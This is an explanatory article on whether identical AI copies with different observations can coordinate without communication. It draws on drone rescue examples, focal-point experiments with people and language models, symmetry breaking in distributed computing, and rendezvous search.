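# Coordination without communication among identical AI copies that see different things

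## What is the claim that identical copies need no messages?

Coordination without communication is the problem of acting together when the members of a group cannot exchange messages. Two friends face it when they lose each other in a crowd and their phones are dead. AI systems face it too, but they have an unusual advantage because software can be copied exactly. Every copy of an AI system contains the same instructions (or, in a neural network, the same learned numbers), so each copy might work out what the others are about to do by running those instructions itself. If that worked in every situation, a thousand copies could coordinate without sending any messages.

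It works in some situations and fails in others, and a good deal of the difference comes down to what each copy has observed.

### Drones without a radio

In a hypothetical example, a rescue service sends six identical drones over a flooded district. All six run the same software and share the goal of getting as many people as possible out alive. For the first twenty minutes they exchange positions and camera images by radio. Then a mast falls and the radio stops working. Each drone now has only its own camera, its own position and whatever it received before the failure.

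The drones' next task depends on the situation below them. Suppose several groups of people are waiting on rooftops, and each group needs a raft so heavy that only six drones together can lift it. The drones can start with any group, but all six must pick the same one. If five go to the mill and one goes to the school, neither group gets a raft. This is a *matching task*, which succeeds only if the copies choose the same action. Suppose instead that there are six groups, and each needs a single drone to drop a bundle of life jackets. If two drones go to the mill, another group gets no life jackets. This is a *differing task*, which succeeds only if the copies choose different actions or roles.

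A *policy* is the rule that maps everything an agent has observed so far to its next action, or to probabilities over actions. A *copy* is one of several agents that run the same policy, each on its own inputs. A copy's *local history* is its sequence of observations and actions, which the other copies may not have had. A *link* is any channel that copies use to send each other messages during the task, such as the radio in this example, a network connection or a shared file.

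The same terms apply to a language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot. Its policy is the trained network and the procedure for picking each next word, and its local history is all the text available to it, including any hidden instructions from the operator. Two sessions of one model that start from different instructions are therefore two copies with the same policy but different histories. In this usage, the instructions give the copies different inputs but do not make them different agents.

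### The argument and its missing premise

Take two of the drones, A and B, just after the radio fails. The case for doing without messages runs like this:

1. B runs the same policy as A.
2. A policy turns a local history into an action.
3. A is able to run B's policy, because it is also A's own.
4. So A can find B's next action by working out what A itself would do.
5. B can do the same for A, and the two can fit their actions together without a message.

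The first three steps are sound. The fourth does not follow from them. A policy yields an action only once it has a history to work on, and the history that settles B's next action is B's. When A works out what it would do, it uses its own. To get from there to B's action, the argument needs a further premise: A knows B's local history, or at least knows that whatever differs between the two histories makes no difference to the action. ("Knows" means nothing grand here. It means that A's own history contains the information or allows A to compute it.)

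Suppose A's camera picks up a distress flare over the mill while B is flying behind a ridge. The policy sends any drone that has seen a flare towards it, and any drone with no new information to the last site the group discussed by radio, which was the school. A's own choice is the mill, so it predicts that B will go there too. B goes to the school instead. A's prediction would have been correct for any drone with A's view of the valley, but B had a different view, even though it was a perfect copy.

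A could do better by running the policy on a history that it reconstructs for B, one with a ridge in the way and no flare. But that is harder than asking "what would I do?", and its success depends on how much A can infer about B's surroundings. B is in a worse position, since nothing in its history suggests that there is a flare. The team's resulting loss does not come from any flaw in the copies.

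Now suppose instead that the two histories are the same. If the policy involves no chance, A and B will take the same action whether or not either predicts anything. In a matching task, that is what they need. (People in the same position have to rely on a focal point, an option that stands out to all of them.) In a differing task, it makes them fail, and all each drone learns from an accurate prediction is that it is about to collide with the other. So the prediction in step 4 takes no extra work when the histories are the same. It would be most useful when they differ, but that is also when the missing premise is hardest to establish.

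A smaller complication is that a policy may assign probabilities to actions and then pick one at random. A could then know B's entire history and still know only how likely B is to take each action.

### What "identical" covers

The word "identical" can refer to several things that the drones may or may not share. The argument starts from a shared policy, which a manufacturer can guarantee by copying a file. Agents can share a policy without sharing a goal, and the reverse. A chess program playing against itself uses the same policy on both sides but has directly opposed goals, while a drone and a human helicopter crew can have the same goal and very different policies. The drones here always share a goal, so their failures come from missing information or the symmetry between them, never from a conflict of interest.

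Third, copying the file does not ensure that the drones have the same inputs, which depend on where each one flies and what its camera records. Fourth, the drones may use different random numbers. If each drone flips its own electronic coin, two drones with the same policy and the same inputs can still act differently. If the rescue service loads the same list of random numbers into all six before take-off, they can make a joint choice that no outsider could foresee.

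Apart from sharing a policy, a team has three ordinary ways to coordinate. Its members can send each other messages. They can also watch each other. For example, a drone that sees its partner bank towards the mill gains information without receiving a message. Finally, the members or the people who built them can agree on something beforehand, such as a rule that every drone goes to the northernmost site on the list if the radio fails.

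Prior agreement makes the phrase "no messages" ambiguous. The rescue service fixes the drones' policy before take-off, so the policy can include a standing rule such as meeting at the northernmost site. Drones that follow this rule manage without a link during the task, but their designers did the coordinating a week earlier. On the modest reading of the claim, this counts as a success, though an unsurprising one, since human crews with written procedures do the same. On the ambitious reading, copies would find each other even in situations nobody had foreseen, purely because each can consult itself. Only the ambitious reading needs the premise about local histories.

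### Who has claimed it

The writers who come closest to the claim were mostly asking why large groups of digital minds might outperform large groups of humans. They say copies have shared goals, shared skills and very good channels for talking to one another. The argument above depends on a separate advantage, copies' ability to predict one another, which is easy to read into passages that don't mention it.

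Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) considers emulations, software models detailed enough to reproduce the behaviour of a particular human brain. An owner could save an emulation in a known state, test copies of it exhaustively to establish their loyalties, and then make as many more as the work required. Shulman argues that such copies could "coordinate to solve collective action problems even in the absence of overarching legal constraints". A collective action problem is one in which everybody gains if all contribute, yet each does better by leaving the work to the rest. The copies could therefore cooperate without a court or a police force, but Shulman does not suggest that they could do so without messages. In his example of joint inspection teams, which mix copies from rival powers to enforce a treaty, the members can communicate, though he would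 restrict them to short, public messages so that nobody could smuggle in a code.

Shulman also worried that copies might come to hold different values as their experiences differ. His remedy was to delete each copy after a limited time and start a fresh one from the saved state. But copies' experiences differ as soon as they start work, and this makes them worse at predicting each other long before it changes their goals. A drone can keep the same goal for a whole mission, but its picture of the flood may differ from its partners' within seconds of losing radio contact.

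In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson summarized Shulman's abstract argument as saying that coordination can bring huge gains and that "sharing values eases coordination". "Eases" seems about right, and it is a much weaker claim than "makes messages unnecessary". Hanson's *The Age of Em*, which describes an economy of emulations, gives more weight to copying itself. His "ems" reproduce "via exact copies", usually a whole team at a time. A team copied whole would presumably keep its skills and its settled ways of working together. This prior agreement would help even if no two members of the team were copies of each other.

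*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) separates these advantages most carefully, treating copyability, perfect co-operation, better communication and the transfer of skills under four headings. Minds with the same goals and no self-interest would co-operate with "no costs from defection or from systems for enforcing co-operation". Copying alone does not guarantee this. Sotala allows that uploads (human minds moved into software) might co-operate no better than people do now, in which case large numbers of copies would drive down wages without being able to use their combined wealth as a group. In Sotala's account, similarity improves the messages between copies but does not replace them. Two copies would have very similar concepts and so would misunderstand each other less. Digital minds could also transmit far more per second than people can.

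Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* has a similar list. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises the relevant chapter as saying that digital minds "could have well aligned goals as a result of this duplication", and that some kinds of AI could share memories. Shared memory would supply the premise missing in the drone case, because a drone with B's memories has B's local history. But the memories would have to get from one drone to the other, and the radio is down.

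Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *What fully automated firms will look like*, imagines a company in which copies of one AI do the work of tens of thousands of managers. The copies share skills and goals, since they arrive already trained and none of them is "optimizing for something other than Google's bottom line". But Patel still relies on messages to coordinate them. He pictures "shooting lossless latent representations to an exact copy of you", where a latent representation is the internal numerical state of a neural network, and he adds a central AI that absorbs what all the specialised copies have learned. He gives only a 25% chance that such firms will work roughly this way. The essay gives no reason to expect the copies to stay coordinated without communication.

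Parallel work can also be mistaken for coordination. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic set a swarm of AI agents to look for software vulnerabilities. No agent directly relied on another's work, and one agent's missed bug did not undermine the rest. Where agents do depend on each other, as they do on larger software projects, the researchers write that "coordination gets much more difficult". A thousand copies doing a thousand separable jobs would show how easily software multiplies labour, but very little about whether any copy could tell what another was doing.

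Mutual prediction proper belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. Under evidential decision theory, an agent weighs each option by what choosing it would indicate about the rest of the world. A copy's choice indicates that other copies in the same situation will choose the same way, so the copy can treat its own decision as evidence about theirs. The missing premise is again that the copies are in the same situation. When drone A sees a flare on its camera, its decision is evidence about what a drone does after seeing a flare, and B has not seen one.

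## Can copies that see the same thing settle on the same choice?

If the six drones have the same local history, including a list of rooftops in the same order, and their policy involves no chance, they all fly to the same roof. But most language models usually pick each next word by a weighted random draw, so two copies can read the same text and give different answers. Experiments are needed to measure how often they agree.

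People face a harder form of this matching task because no two people share a policy. Economists have studied how people manage it since 1960, and the experiments on language models take their questions and their measure of success from that research.

### Options that differ only in name

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling reported how an informal sample of people, many from around New Haven, Connecticut, answered a set of puzzles. In one, two people have to meet in New York City but haven't agreed on a place or time and can't contact each other. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. (Trains from New Haven arrive at Grand Central, so people from elsewhere might have chosen a different place.) In another puzzle, two people each name heads or tails and win a prize if they match. Of those who answered,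 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails. Two people drawn at random from that group would match about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for two people who tossed coins.

Standard game theory can't explain the 75%, because it describes a game by the payoffs for each combination of choices and ignores what the choices are called. If both players name heads, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither could gain by changing only their own choice. The same is true if both name tails, and the prize is the same. If the names of the two sides were swapped, the description of the game wouldn't change, so no argument from the payoffs can favour heads.

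Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, analyze players who ignore the names of the options. Such players can only choose at random, giving every option the same probability. With *n* options, two such players match with probability 1/*n* and differ with probability (*n* − 1)/*n*. If the options are the 26 letters of the alphabet, they match about 4% of the time and differ about 96% of the time. So in theory, matching is harder than differing. People and language models both match much more than 4% of the time by using the names.

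### What makes an option stand out

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, asked two groups the same open questions. The 88 people in the picking group could give any answer they liked. The 90 in the coordinating group earned money for giving the same answer as a partner they could not talk to. Asked for a boy's name, 9% of the pickers wrote John, compared with 50% of the coordinators. Asked for a positive number, 11% of the pickers wrote 7, their most common answer, while 40% of the coordinators wrote 1.

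Mehta and colleagues explain such results with three kinds of salience. *Primary salience* is an option's tendency to come to mind when nothing depends on matching, and John has a little of it. People rely on *secondary salience* when they choose whatever they expect to come to their partner's mind, or whatever they think their partner expects them to choose. This can turn a small lead into a large one, which is probably what happened with John. An option has *Schelling salience* if a clear rule singles it out, whether or not many people would have picked it spontaneously. Few people think of 1 when asked for a number, but it is the first number, and a partner might well also think of the rule "take the first".

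Mehta and colleagues measured success with a *coordination index*, the probability that two people drawn at random from a group gave the same answer. Suppose ten people choose among five rooftops, and six choose the mill, three the school and one the church. There are 10 × 9 = 90 ways to draw one person and then another. In 6 × 5 = 30 of these, both chose the mill, and in 3 × 2 = 6, both chose the school. The index is 36/90, or 0.4.

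The index measures how often people match, not how they reason. In *Explaining Focal Points* (2010), Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues tested two accounts of that reasoning. The first, cognitive hierarchy theory, is a version of level-k reasoning. Level-0 people pick what appeals to them, a level-1 person makes the best reply to a level-0 partner, a level-2 person allows for partners who do that, and so on. The second is *team reasoning*, in which each person works out which rule would serve the pair best if both followed it, and then follows it.

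Level-k reasoning and team reasoning can lead to different choices. Imagine three options worth 10, 10 and 9 points, where nothing distinguishes the two 10s and both players get the points only if they match. A level-0 player is drawn to the higher number and picks one of the 10s. The best reply is also to pick a 10, which gives an even chance of matching and so 5 points on average. Higher levels of reasoning give the same result. Two team reasoners would both choose the 9, because it is the only option that stands out, and would get 9 points every time.

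Bardsley and colleagues found strong support for team reasoning in an experiment in Amsterdam and support for cognitive hierarchy theory in another in Nottingham. A later analysis in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) fits the Amsterdam result. People in Amsterdam moved towards options that lacked a feature all the others had, but only when the task was to coordinate, and this made them match more often. In *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017) studied games with three possible agreements, two of them mirror images of each other. People were more likely to reason as a team when the best agreement for the team also gave the players more equal payoffs, and less likely when both players would have got more from either mirror image than from the third agreement, as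 with the 9 and the two 10s.

Copies of a program can do well here without either kind of reasoning, and without superrationality (the idea that an agent should choose on the assumption that anyone who reasons identically will choose the same). A fixed tie-break is enough, provided both copies receive the options in the same order. If each takes the first of the tied options, they choose the same 10 and earn one point more than the team reasoners.

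Focal points often fail between people because their interests differ, if only slightly. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, offered pairs a choice between two Chicago skyscrapers. When both buildings paid the same, most people chose the better-known Sears Tower. When each partner stood to gain a dollar more from a different building, far fewer pairs matched. Even a small difference gives each person a reason to favour one option and to wonder whether their partner favours the other.

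Copies that share one goal avoid this failure. If one rooftop had a higher payoff than the other, the six drones would even find it easier to choose, because they would all want the better one.

### Sixteen language models and their copies

Ballestero and colleagues repeated Mehta and colleagues' experiment with 301 people in the United States and 16 language models. They used 12 open questions, such as "name a city in the world" or "name a colour". In the picking arm, any valid answer would do. In the coordination arm, a matching task, the reward depended on giving the same answer as a partner. In the divergence arm, a differing task that they added to the original experiment, it depended on giving a different answer. The people could win a one-dollar bonus, while the models were just told that there was a reward and that another language model was answering the same question.

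Each model answered each question 50 times in each arm, for a total of 28,800 answers. Each answer came from a separate session with no shared memory. Any two answers from one model to one question are therefore the choices of two copies with identical histories, and only the random sampling of words can make them differ. The table gives the *agreement rate*, also called the coordination index, averaged over questions and, for the language models, over models or pairs of models.

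| Task | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking (no reward for matching or differing) | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Coordination (reward for matching) | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Divergence (reward for differing) | 3.5% | 27% | 9% |

Copies made the same choice more than twice as often as people when matching was rewarded, but also nearly eight times as often when differing was rewarded. Pairs of different models matched at rates between those of copies and people in all three arms, so part of the apparent advantage of being copies also exists between models from separate companies, whose training data overlap.

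The divergence figures do not come from a shortage of answers. When Ballestero and colleagues asked the models for lists of up to 100 valid answers per topic, they produced them easily. When a model then had to choose from its own list at random, two copies agreed only 12% of the time. In the divergence arm itself, the models' written reasoning often had the right idea, which was to avoid the obvious and name something obscure. The trouble was that they tended to think of the same obscure things. Almost a third of all the models' answers to the letter question were Q, over a quarter of the colours were teal, and Ulaanbaatar tied with Kyoto as the most common city. Among the people, no letter got more than about 7%. (Copies with identical inputs also face a symmetry that clever reasoning alone cannot remove.)

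Ballestero and colleagues also varied the *temperature*, the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. At the lowest temperature each model allowed, agreement between copies rose in all three arms. At the highest, it fell, but by too little to rule out chance. Lowering the temperature to help copies match therefore also makes them worse at differing. At every setting tested, copies were better than people at matching and worse at differing.

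In another variation, each session played on behalf of a fictional person, with an age, an occupation and other traits copied from one of the human participants. These personas made the copies agree less in every arm, as expected when their instructions differ. Copies with personas still did significantly worse than people when the goal was to choose differently. For pairs drawn from all the models, personas made it harder to match and no easier to differ.

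### Responding alike or reasoning about each other

The 72% is doubtful evidence that copies can predict each other, because they already agreed 58% of the time in the picking arm, where they had no reason to think about a partner. The reward for matching added 14 percentage points for copies, 16 for pairs of different models and 17 for people. Since these gains are so similar, most of the copies' lead must come from their higher agreement without the reward. Copies did have less room to improve, and the reward removed about a third of their remaining disagreement, compared with a fifth for people. That may reflect some extra skill at finding focal points, but it explains only a small part of their lead.

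The results for single models point the same way. Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google, agreed with itself 92% of the time in the picking arm, 92% in the coordination arm and 93% in the divergence arm. It gave nearly the same answers whatever the reward was, which made its copies the best in the study at matching and by far the worst at differing. Claude 4 Sonnet, from Anthropic, actually agreed with itself less when matching paid, at 79%, than when it was free to pick, at 89%. Thinking about a partner seems to have disturbed an agreement that was already there. At the other end, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 61% to 85% when matching paid and down to 12% when differing did, so some models adjust a great deal. (All 16 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may adjust more.)

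Ballestero and colleagues also tested whether it helps a model to know that its partner is a copy. The instructions in the main experiment described the partner only as "another LLM", while those in a variation described it as an identical copy. Agreement rose by 1.7 points when matching was rewarded and fell by 2.0 points when differing was rewarded. Both changes were improvements, but small enough to be chance. The models did take in the information, because their written reasoning mentioned copies far more often and, when differing was rewarded, turned more to randomising. Models not trained to reason step by step improved significantly when differing was rewarded, where they had been weakest. Knowing about the copy made hardly any difference to matching, though.

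If the models had been matching by working out what an identical system would do, the information should have helped them more than that. They may have learned little from it because they already expected "another LLM" to be much like themselves, but that doesn't explain the 58% in the picking arm.

Some of the models' answers show that they adapted to the task. They chose the number 1 in about 6% of cases when free to pick a number, and in 79% when matching was rewarded. Their most common city changed from Tokyo in the picking arm to Paris in the coordination arm, where Paris made up 53% of the answers. These shifts resemble what Mehta and colleagues saw in people. However, a model could make them just by sensing which answers are obvious to everybody, without any idea of its partner's policy. On the evidence so far, copies match mainly because they respond alike, with some help from focal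 points and very little from reasoning about each other as copies.

The drones can agree this way with no extra work, but only if their inputs are the same, sometimes even in details that nobody thought mattered.

### The same options in a different order

The order of a list is one such detail. Aharon and colleagues asked more than 20 models the questions from the Amsterdam and Nottingham experiments. Unlike the open questions of Ballestero and colleagues, these offer a short list of options, such as five times of the week. The researchers gave the models each question 30 times in each of three random orders, so two answers to the same question often came from lists with the same options in a different order.

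Following Bardsley and colleagues, they used three instructions: pick an option, guess what a partner picks, or coordinate with a partner. To compare questions with different numbers of options, they multiplied each question's coordination index by its number of options. This normalised index is about 1 if people choose at random and equals the number of options if everybody agrees. In the rooftop example above, which has five options, an index of 0.4 becomes 5 × 0.4 = 2.

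The main analysis pooled the answers of seven open models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families. These answers agreed more than people's did when the instruction was just to pick. When the instruction was to guess or coordinate, the models' answers agreed about as much as people's on the Amsterdam questions and less on the Nottingham ones.

Models agreed more when Aharon and colleagues pooled only models from one family, such as three versions of Llama, because their answers varied less. Models in a family are not copies, but they have more in common than models from different developers, so the result fits the difference between copies and mixed pairs that Ballestero and colleagues found. Aharon and colleagues write that people still did better on the Nottingham questions, but their averages don't fully support this. With the instruction to coordinate, Llama scored 2.50 on those questions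 and Qwen 2.14, compared with 2.18 for people.

The biggest failures came where people shared an expectation that the models missed. Given a choice of Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night or Wednesday evening, people trying to match overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. From a list of imaginary winnings, people chose money and reached a normalised index of 4.33 out of 5, while the models leaned towards chocolate and reached 2.71. From a list of years, people tended to choose 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it was the only prime. Pooling the answers of GPT-oss-120B (an open model from OpenAI) with those of the people in Nottingham lowered the index by 0.87 compared with the people alone. A focal point for a group of models may therefore not help a team that includes humans.

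On a question about places (Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario), people converged on Florida. The models tended to pick whichever option came first. They would have agreed almost perfectly if every copy had received the list in the same order, but the lists were shuffled, so they chose almost at random. Having the same policy and the same five names was not enough for the copies to coordinate, because their rule depended on the order of the list. A drone that picks the first rooftop on its list has the same problem if its partners sorted their lists differently.

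More reasoning did not reliably help. When Aharon and colleagues ran the two GPT-oss models at low, medium and high reasoning effort, the higher settings gave no clear gain in coordination and sometimes did worse. The larger model often wrote long justifications and then defaulted to the first option in the list. On the Nottingham questions, its reasoning could also lead it away from an easy answer. When the instructions invited it to think about local culture, it often chose 1978 over 2000 because Nottingham Forest won the football league in 1978. Ballestero and colleagues likewise found that models trained to reason were no better than other models at making the same choice, though they were better at making different ones.

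Changing the instructions helped more. When told that they and their partner came from Nottingham and should choose accordingly, the models settled on Saturday night almost every time, with an index of 4.74. This instruction had no effect on the question about places. Telling the models to choose the option most unlike the rest worked better there, and they almost always chose Ontario, the only Canadian province on the list. For the imaginary winnings, this second instruction raised the index from 2.71 to 3.25, and the most common answer became "win nothing".

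These instructions are a form of prior agreement. A rule based on the content of the options still works after someone shuffles the list. If the partners are all copies, the rule does not have to reflect what people would choose, so Ontario is as good a meeting point as Florida.

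## Can copies that see the same thing take different roles?

A rule such as "take the northernmost site" brings all six drones to one rooftop, which is what the heavy raft requires. If six groups each need a single drone with life jackets, the same rule leaves five groups with nothing. No rule can send the drones to different groups as long as nothing distinguishes one drone from another.

### Why perfect copies cannot separate themselves

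Like drones A and B earlier, two copies with the same local history and a deterministic policy fail on their first attempt at a task that requires different actions. Trying again doesn't help as long as they observe the same things, because each copy adds the same action and result to its history and so chooses the same next action. *Symmetry breaking* is anything that makes agents in identical situations act differently, such as a serial number or a private coin flip.

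Further reasoning is not enough to make the drones choose different buildings. Drone A might expect B to take the mill and so choose the school. B reasons in the same way and also chooses the school. If A foresees this and switches back to the mill, so does B. Because both drones run the same policy, they follow the same chain of reasoning and make the same choice.

The same thing happens in *LoopBench* (2025), a test in which 3, 5 or 11 agents form a ring and each repeatedly picks one of two colours, trying to differ from its neighbours. Because the number of agents is odd, at least one pair of neighbours must clash, so the aim is to minimise clashes. If every agent starts with red and switches whenever its neighbours match it, the whole ring alternates between blue and red forever. The test compares language models only with methods that use chance, because simple deterministic ones "provably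 fail in symmetric cycles".

Identical copies may be unable to take different roles even if they can exchange messages. In 1980 the computer scientist Dana Angluin studied how identical processors in a network could choose exactly one leader from among themselves. Itai and Rodeh, in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, outline her argument for a ring of four. Processors on opposite sides of the ring can stay in the same state throughout, because they run the same program and receive the same messages. If one declares itself the leader, the other does too. The ring therefore ends up with two leaders or never finishes choosing.

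If six identical drones had a working radio, they would all announce at the same moment that they were taking the mill. Each would receive five announcements identical to its own, so the radio alone would not help them take different roles.

### Private coins and serial numbers

Itai and Rodeh's solution gives every processor its own source of random numbers. At first all the processors are active. In each phase, every active processor becomes a candidate with probability 1/*a*, where *a* is the number still active. Each candidate sends a token round the ring so that every processor can count the candidates. If there is only one candidate, it becomes the leader. If there are several, only they stay active for the next phase, and if there are none, all the active processors try again. With six processors, the first phase produces exactly one candidate about 40% of the time. The method needs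 fewer than three phases on average for a ring of any size, and the average approaches 2.44 as the ring grows.

The method has no guaranteed finishing time, since an unlucky group could keep flipping coins indefinitely. It also requires the number of processors in the ring as an input. Itai and Rodeh show that without this number, any method of computing it has some probability of giving a wrong answer for some ring sizes.

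The drones have lost their link, so they can't count candidates. Suppose each one picks a site at random. Two drones cover two sites half the time. With *n* drones and *n* sites, there are *n*ⁿ equally likely combinations of choices, and *n*! of them send every drone to a different site, so the chance of covering every site is *n*!/*n*ⁿ. That is 120/3,125, or about 3.8%, for five drones and about 1.5% for the six in the example.

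Copies that choose independently can't improve on these figures by favouring some sites. If every copy chooses site 1 with probability *p*₁, site 2 with probability *p*₂ and so on, the chance of covering them all is *n*! × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ, which is highest when the probabilities are equal. The language models in Ballestero and colleagues' divergence arm chose some options more often than others, which is why they kept making the same choices as each other. Random choice works better if partial success counts, because six drones choosing at random reach four of the six sites on average.

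Serial numbers solve the problem. The rescue service numbers the drones from 1 to 6 and adds a rule to their policy that each drone sorts the sites from north to south and takes the one whose place in that order matches its number. The drones still share a policy, but each now has one input that the others lack. They cover all six sites every time, without messages or luck, provided they have the same list of sites. If drone 4 has crashed and the others don't know, the fourth site gets no life jackets.

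The numbers work because each drone knows which numbers the others have. If each drone draws a long random number, its number will almost certainly be unique, but drone A can't tell from its own number whether it ranks first or fifth. The drones would have to exchange their numbers before the radio failed. A shared random seed doesn't help them take different roles either, because it gives every copy the same number.

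### Two searchers and the question of who waits

Different roles can be useful even in a matching task. The mathematician Steve Alpern described an example in 1976. Two people are in separate rooms, each with *n* telephones, and every telephone is wired to one in the other room. At each step, each person picks up a telephone and says hello. They want to reach each other as soon as possible, but they have no common names for the telephones, so they can't agree to use "the first one". Two drones with no shared map or compass would have the same problem if they had to find each other in one of *n* valleys.

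Two searchers trying to meet at one of *n* locations can do so easily if they have distinct roles. One stays put while the other visits the remaining locations in random order, a plan known as "wait for mommy". If they start in different places, they meet after *n*/2 steps on average. Copies can't use this plan if they have no way to tell which of them should wait. In *symmetric rendezvous search*, both searchers must follow the same strategy. *The optimal strategy for symmetric rendezvous search on K3* (Weber, 2009) notes that this strategy must include some random moves, "or else the players will never meet".

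The best-known strategy is one that Anderson and Weber proposed in 1990. Each searcher repeatedly decides at random whether to stay at its starting place for *n* − 1 steps or to tour all the other locations in random order. With three locations, the best probability of staying is 1/3, and each round lasts two steps:

- With probability 1/9, both stay and they do not meet.
- With probability 4/9, one stays and the other tours, so they are certain to meet.
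- With probability 4/9, both tour and they meet half the time.

They therefore meet in two rounds out of three, on average after 1.5 steps of the round. Otherwise, they have used two steps and start again. The expected time *T* satisfies *T* = (2/3 × 1.5) + 1/3 × (2 + *T*), which gives 2.5 steps. Anderson and Weber claimed that no shared strategy could have a shorter expected time for three locations, but this went unproven for about twenty years. Weber's proof appeared in its final form in 2012.

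*Faster Symmetric Rendezvous on Four or More Locations* (Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm, 2026) gives meeting times for larger numbers of locations. Times in the table start with the first move, and the searchers begin in different places.

| Locations | Average steps with distinct roles | Average steps with Anderson and Weber's shared strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 3.42 |
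| 5 | 2.5 | 4.22 |

When there are many locations, the shared strategy takes about 0.829*n* steps, roughly two-thirds longer than the plan with distinct roles. For large *n*, no shared strategy can average less than about 0.639*n*, so a delay of about 28% is unavoidable.

Cembrano and colleagues found a slightly better strategy for any finite number of locations from four up. If a searcher makes three tours in a row and the first two began at the same place, it begins the third there too. If the first two began at different places, it begins the third somewhere new. With four locations, this saves about a thousandth of a step. A single bit of prior information, used to decide whether each searcher waits, would save almost a step and a half.

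### How different surroundings can help

The difference between copies doesn't have to come from the manufacturer. In *Symmetry Breaking in Anonymous Networks*, Boldi, Shammah and colleagues work out exactly which networks of identical processors can choose a leader without using chance. A processor's place in the network can be enough to distinguish it, and so can timing. Two connected processors that always act at the same time can never choose a leader between themselves, but they can if one is guaranteed to act first.

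The processors also have to be able to detect the difference. Boldi and colleagues give an example of a network in which one processor has a unique position, yet no deterministic program can make it the leader. Its position is visible in a diagram of the network, but the processors can't detect it from the information they receive.

For the drones, the obvious difference is location. When the radio failed, each drone had a record of all six positions and knew which one was its own. The policy can tell the northernmost drone to take the northernmost site, the next drone to take the next site, and so on. This works as well as serial numbers, as long as all the drones use the same record and no two of them are so close together that a small error could change their order. (Real aircraft and drones have used built-in addresses and coloured wings for similar purposes.)

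A rule that relies only on a drone's own position is weaker. "Go to the nearest site" works if the drones are spread out like the sites, but it sends two drones to the mill if both are closest to it. It will still usually do better than the same rule applied by six drones hovering at one point. Different observations can disrupt the agreement that copies would otherwise reach automatically in a matching task, but in a differing task they give copies a basis for dividing the work, provided the policy has a rule for using them.

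Experiments with language models suggest that this rule matters a great deal. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes a "symmetry trap" in which identical agents that act at the same time without messages fail both to divide up targets they are competing for and to converge on shared ones. Giving the agents a public role, or relying on the randomness in their word choice, left them choosing the same targets when they needed to divide. Asking them to predict one another led them to choose different targets when they needed to converge. A method that had them reason from the scene they shared worked on both kinds of task in three test environments. A scene can supply a basis for dividing the work, such as who is closest to what, as well as an obvious meeting point.

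### Thirteen language models against themselves

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested copies of 13 language models in about 53,000 games, using both tasks where the copies had to make the same choice and tasks where they had to make different ones. Two were commercial models, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and the other 11 were smaller open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Each game lasted one round, with no messages or shared memory. They told each copy that its counterparts were running the same model.

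In the two-player games, each copy saw a payoff table for two to ten actions and gave a probability for each action. The researchers calculated the pair's expected joint payoff from the two sets of probabilities. They rotated the names of the actions between games so that a model that habitually chose the first option would not seem to be coordinating.

The score compares the joint payoff *a* with three reference values from the same game. *O* is the best joint payoff in the table, *W* is the worst, and *N* is the joint payoff in the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium, meaning one in which both players use the same strategy. The score *s* is

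- (*a* − *N*) / (*O* − *N*) if *a* is at least *N*,
- (*a* − *N*) / (*N* − *W*) if *a* is less than *N*.

In a simple differing task with two actions, each player gets one point if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same. In the symmetric equilibrium, both toss a coin and together earn one point on average, so *N* = 1, *O* = 2 and *W* = 0. A pair that always differs scores +1, a pair that tosses coins scores 0 and a pair that always chooses the same action scores −1.

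The two commercial models did well in nearly all the two-player games. Gemini reached the best joint outcome in five of the seven types of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four types and between 0.47 and 0.60 in the other three. Open models often scored well above 0 when the copies were rewarded for matching. They had the most trouble when the copies were rewarded for choosing different actions, which the researchers call anti-coordination. Several, including Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 4B, scored below −0.5 on this task. In the simple two-action game, a score of −0.5 means that the copies differ only a quarter of the time, as they would if each chose the same action with a probability of about 85%. If they tossed coins instead, they would differ half the time. Larger open models were not consistently better than smaller ones, and having more actions made little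 difference.

Sinishaw and colleagues then tested the open models in games between two teams of two or three agents, where payoffs depended on how many members of each team chose each action. With two actions, the best two models, DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 e4B, scored about 0.5 in congestion games, which penalise crowding onto one resource, but only 0.13 in the coordination game. Every model scored above 0 in threshold games, where the teams earn a reward only if enough members of each team choose a certain action. With three actions, nearly all the scores fell below 0. The same two models scored clearly above 0 only in threshold games, at 0.21 and 0.24, and Gemma 4 e4B's coordination score dropped from 0.13 to −0.12.

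The researchers suggest that agents find it harder to form expectations about their teammates when a team can split in more ways. A team of three can split between two actions in 4 ways and among three actions in 10, so adding the third action raises the number of possible outcomes in a game between two such teams from 16 to 100. The number of outcomes can't be the whole explanation, because the two-player games with ten actions also had 100 and showed no such collapse. Sinishaw and colleagues did not test the two commercial models in teams because of the cost, so the collapse may not extend to stronger models.

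### What the scores can and cannot show

"Beating Nash" is an easier test than it sounds, because the baseline is the worst symmetric equilibrium. In a simple matching game with ten actions, both players in that equilibrium choose at random and match 10% of the time. A pair that matched only half the time would beat this baseline, with a score of 0.44.

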